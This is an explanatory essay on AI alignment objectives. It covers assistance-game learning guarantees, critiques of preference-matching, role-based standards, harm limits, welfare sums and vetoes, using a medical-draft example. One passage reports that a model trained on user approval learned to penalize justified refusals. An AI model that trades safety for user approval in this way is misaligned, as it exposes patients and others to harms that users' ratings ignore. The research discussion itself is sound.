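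*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the average reward of the person and assistant is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game, although a method may do better in particular ones. Halving the average shortfall from the 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and assistant agree on a code beforehand.

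The guarantee also depends on two assumptions that may fail for chatbots. The first is that the assistant sees the true reward after each round, whereas a chatbot usually sees at most a rating. The second is that the person's preferences can change, but not in response to the assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences depend on earlier rounds.

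### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, objects to matching a person's preferences as an approach to alignment. People form preferences from values and reasons, which a list of their choices leaves out. Someone deciding between two careers may find neither better, and a system that assigns each a score will invent an answer. People can also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, or have preferences that nobody should help satisfy.

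"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. It would admit when it is unsure what a person wants, help her understand hard choices but leave them to her, and refuse to harm others. It would still use her preferences as information, but satisfying them would not define success.

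The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. Choosing lenses is usually like this. But British optometrists already work under a role-based standard, which requires them to prescribe in the patient's best interests. The constrained objective can treat such standards as floors and use A to rank only the options that meet them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues that a non-negotiable floor should come first, even though it rules out many preferences people really have.

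Someone still has to set the standards and decide whether an answer meets them. Sophie Bridgers, writing on the Alignment Forum in another context, argues that an action cannot be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. Human judgement is therefore still necessary, though she thinks it should go beyond introspection and preference judgements. Human judgements can also be noisy and incomplete, as the disagreements between experts and patients in the British recheck study suggest.

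Standards are also hard to express in a form a computer can use. *Full-Stack Alignment* favours "thick" models of value, which try to represent what people care about and the norms they share, but concedes that these are mostly theoretical and have few implementations. For now, acceptance is easier to measure than compliance with the ideal of a good assistant. That is a good reason to use acceptance as evidence, but it doesn't make it the right goal.

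### Effects on other people

The doctor may accept a reply that the patient would not. A brief draft may save the doctor time but omit a warning the patient needed. Likewise, a driver may be satisfied with her glasses even if a pedestrian would not accept the risk.

A limit on harm can make the objective account for the patient. Suppose, for illustration, that the detailed, plain and brief drafts carry a 1%, 2% and 6% risk of harming her, and the limit is 3%. The plain draft is still the best one allowed. If better evidence raised its estimated risk to 4%, only the detailed draft would be allowed, even though the doctor is least likely to keep it. The limit should also depend on the number of replies, since a 0.1% risk per reply means about one harmed patient a day at a thousand replies a day.

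Training on users' approval can work against such protection. Han and colleagues found that their Love model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely respond well when a chatbot refuses them. Filtering the training data helped little, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

Another approach adds up everyone's welfare:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U on the right is one person's welfare and each w is its weight. The economist John Harsanyi proved that an AI's objective must have this form if the AI and all the people it affects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and have the same beliefs, and if the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. But in a sum, small time savings for thousands of doctors can outweigh serious harm to one patient. Ratings also don't measure welfare in units that a developer can add across people.

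Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some people should have a veto. Most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably refuse. When judging harm, a developer could give more weight to the people most likely to suffer it, who often know more about its effects.

Vetoes become impractical when an output affects many people. If 20 people each independently had a 10% chance of vetoing an output, only 12% of outputs would survive. Vetoes are therefore better for protecting specific rights, such as copyright or medical confidentiality, than for registering general dislike. For diffuse harms, the developer can set a limit with the people affected and then measure what happens to them, because the user's acceptance or rejection of an output doesn't measure its effect on others.
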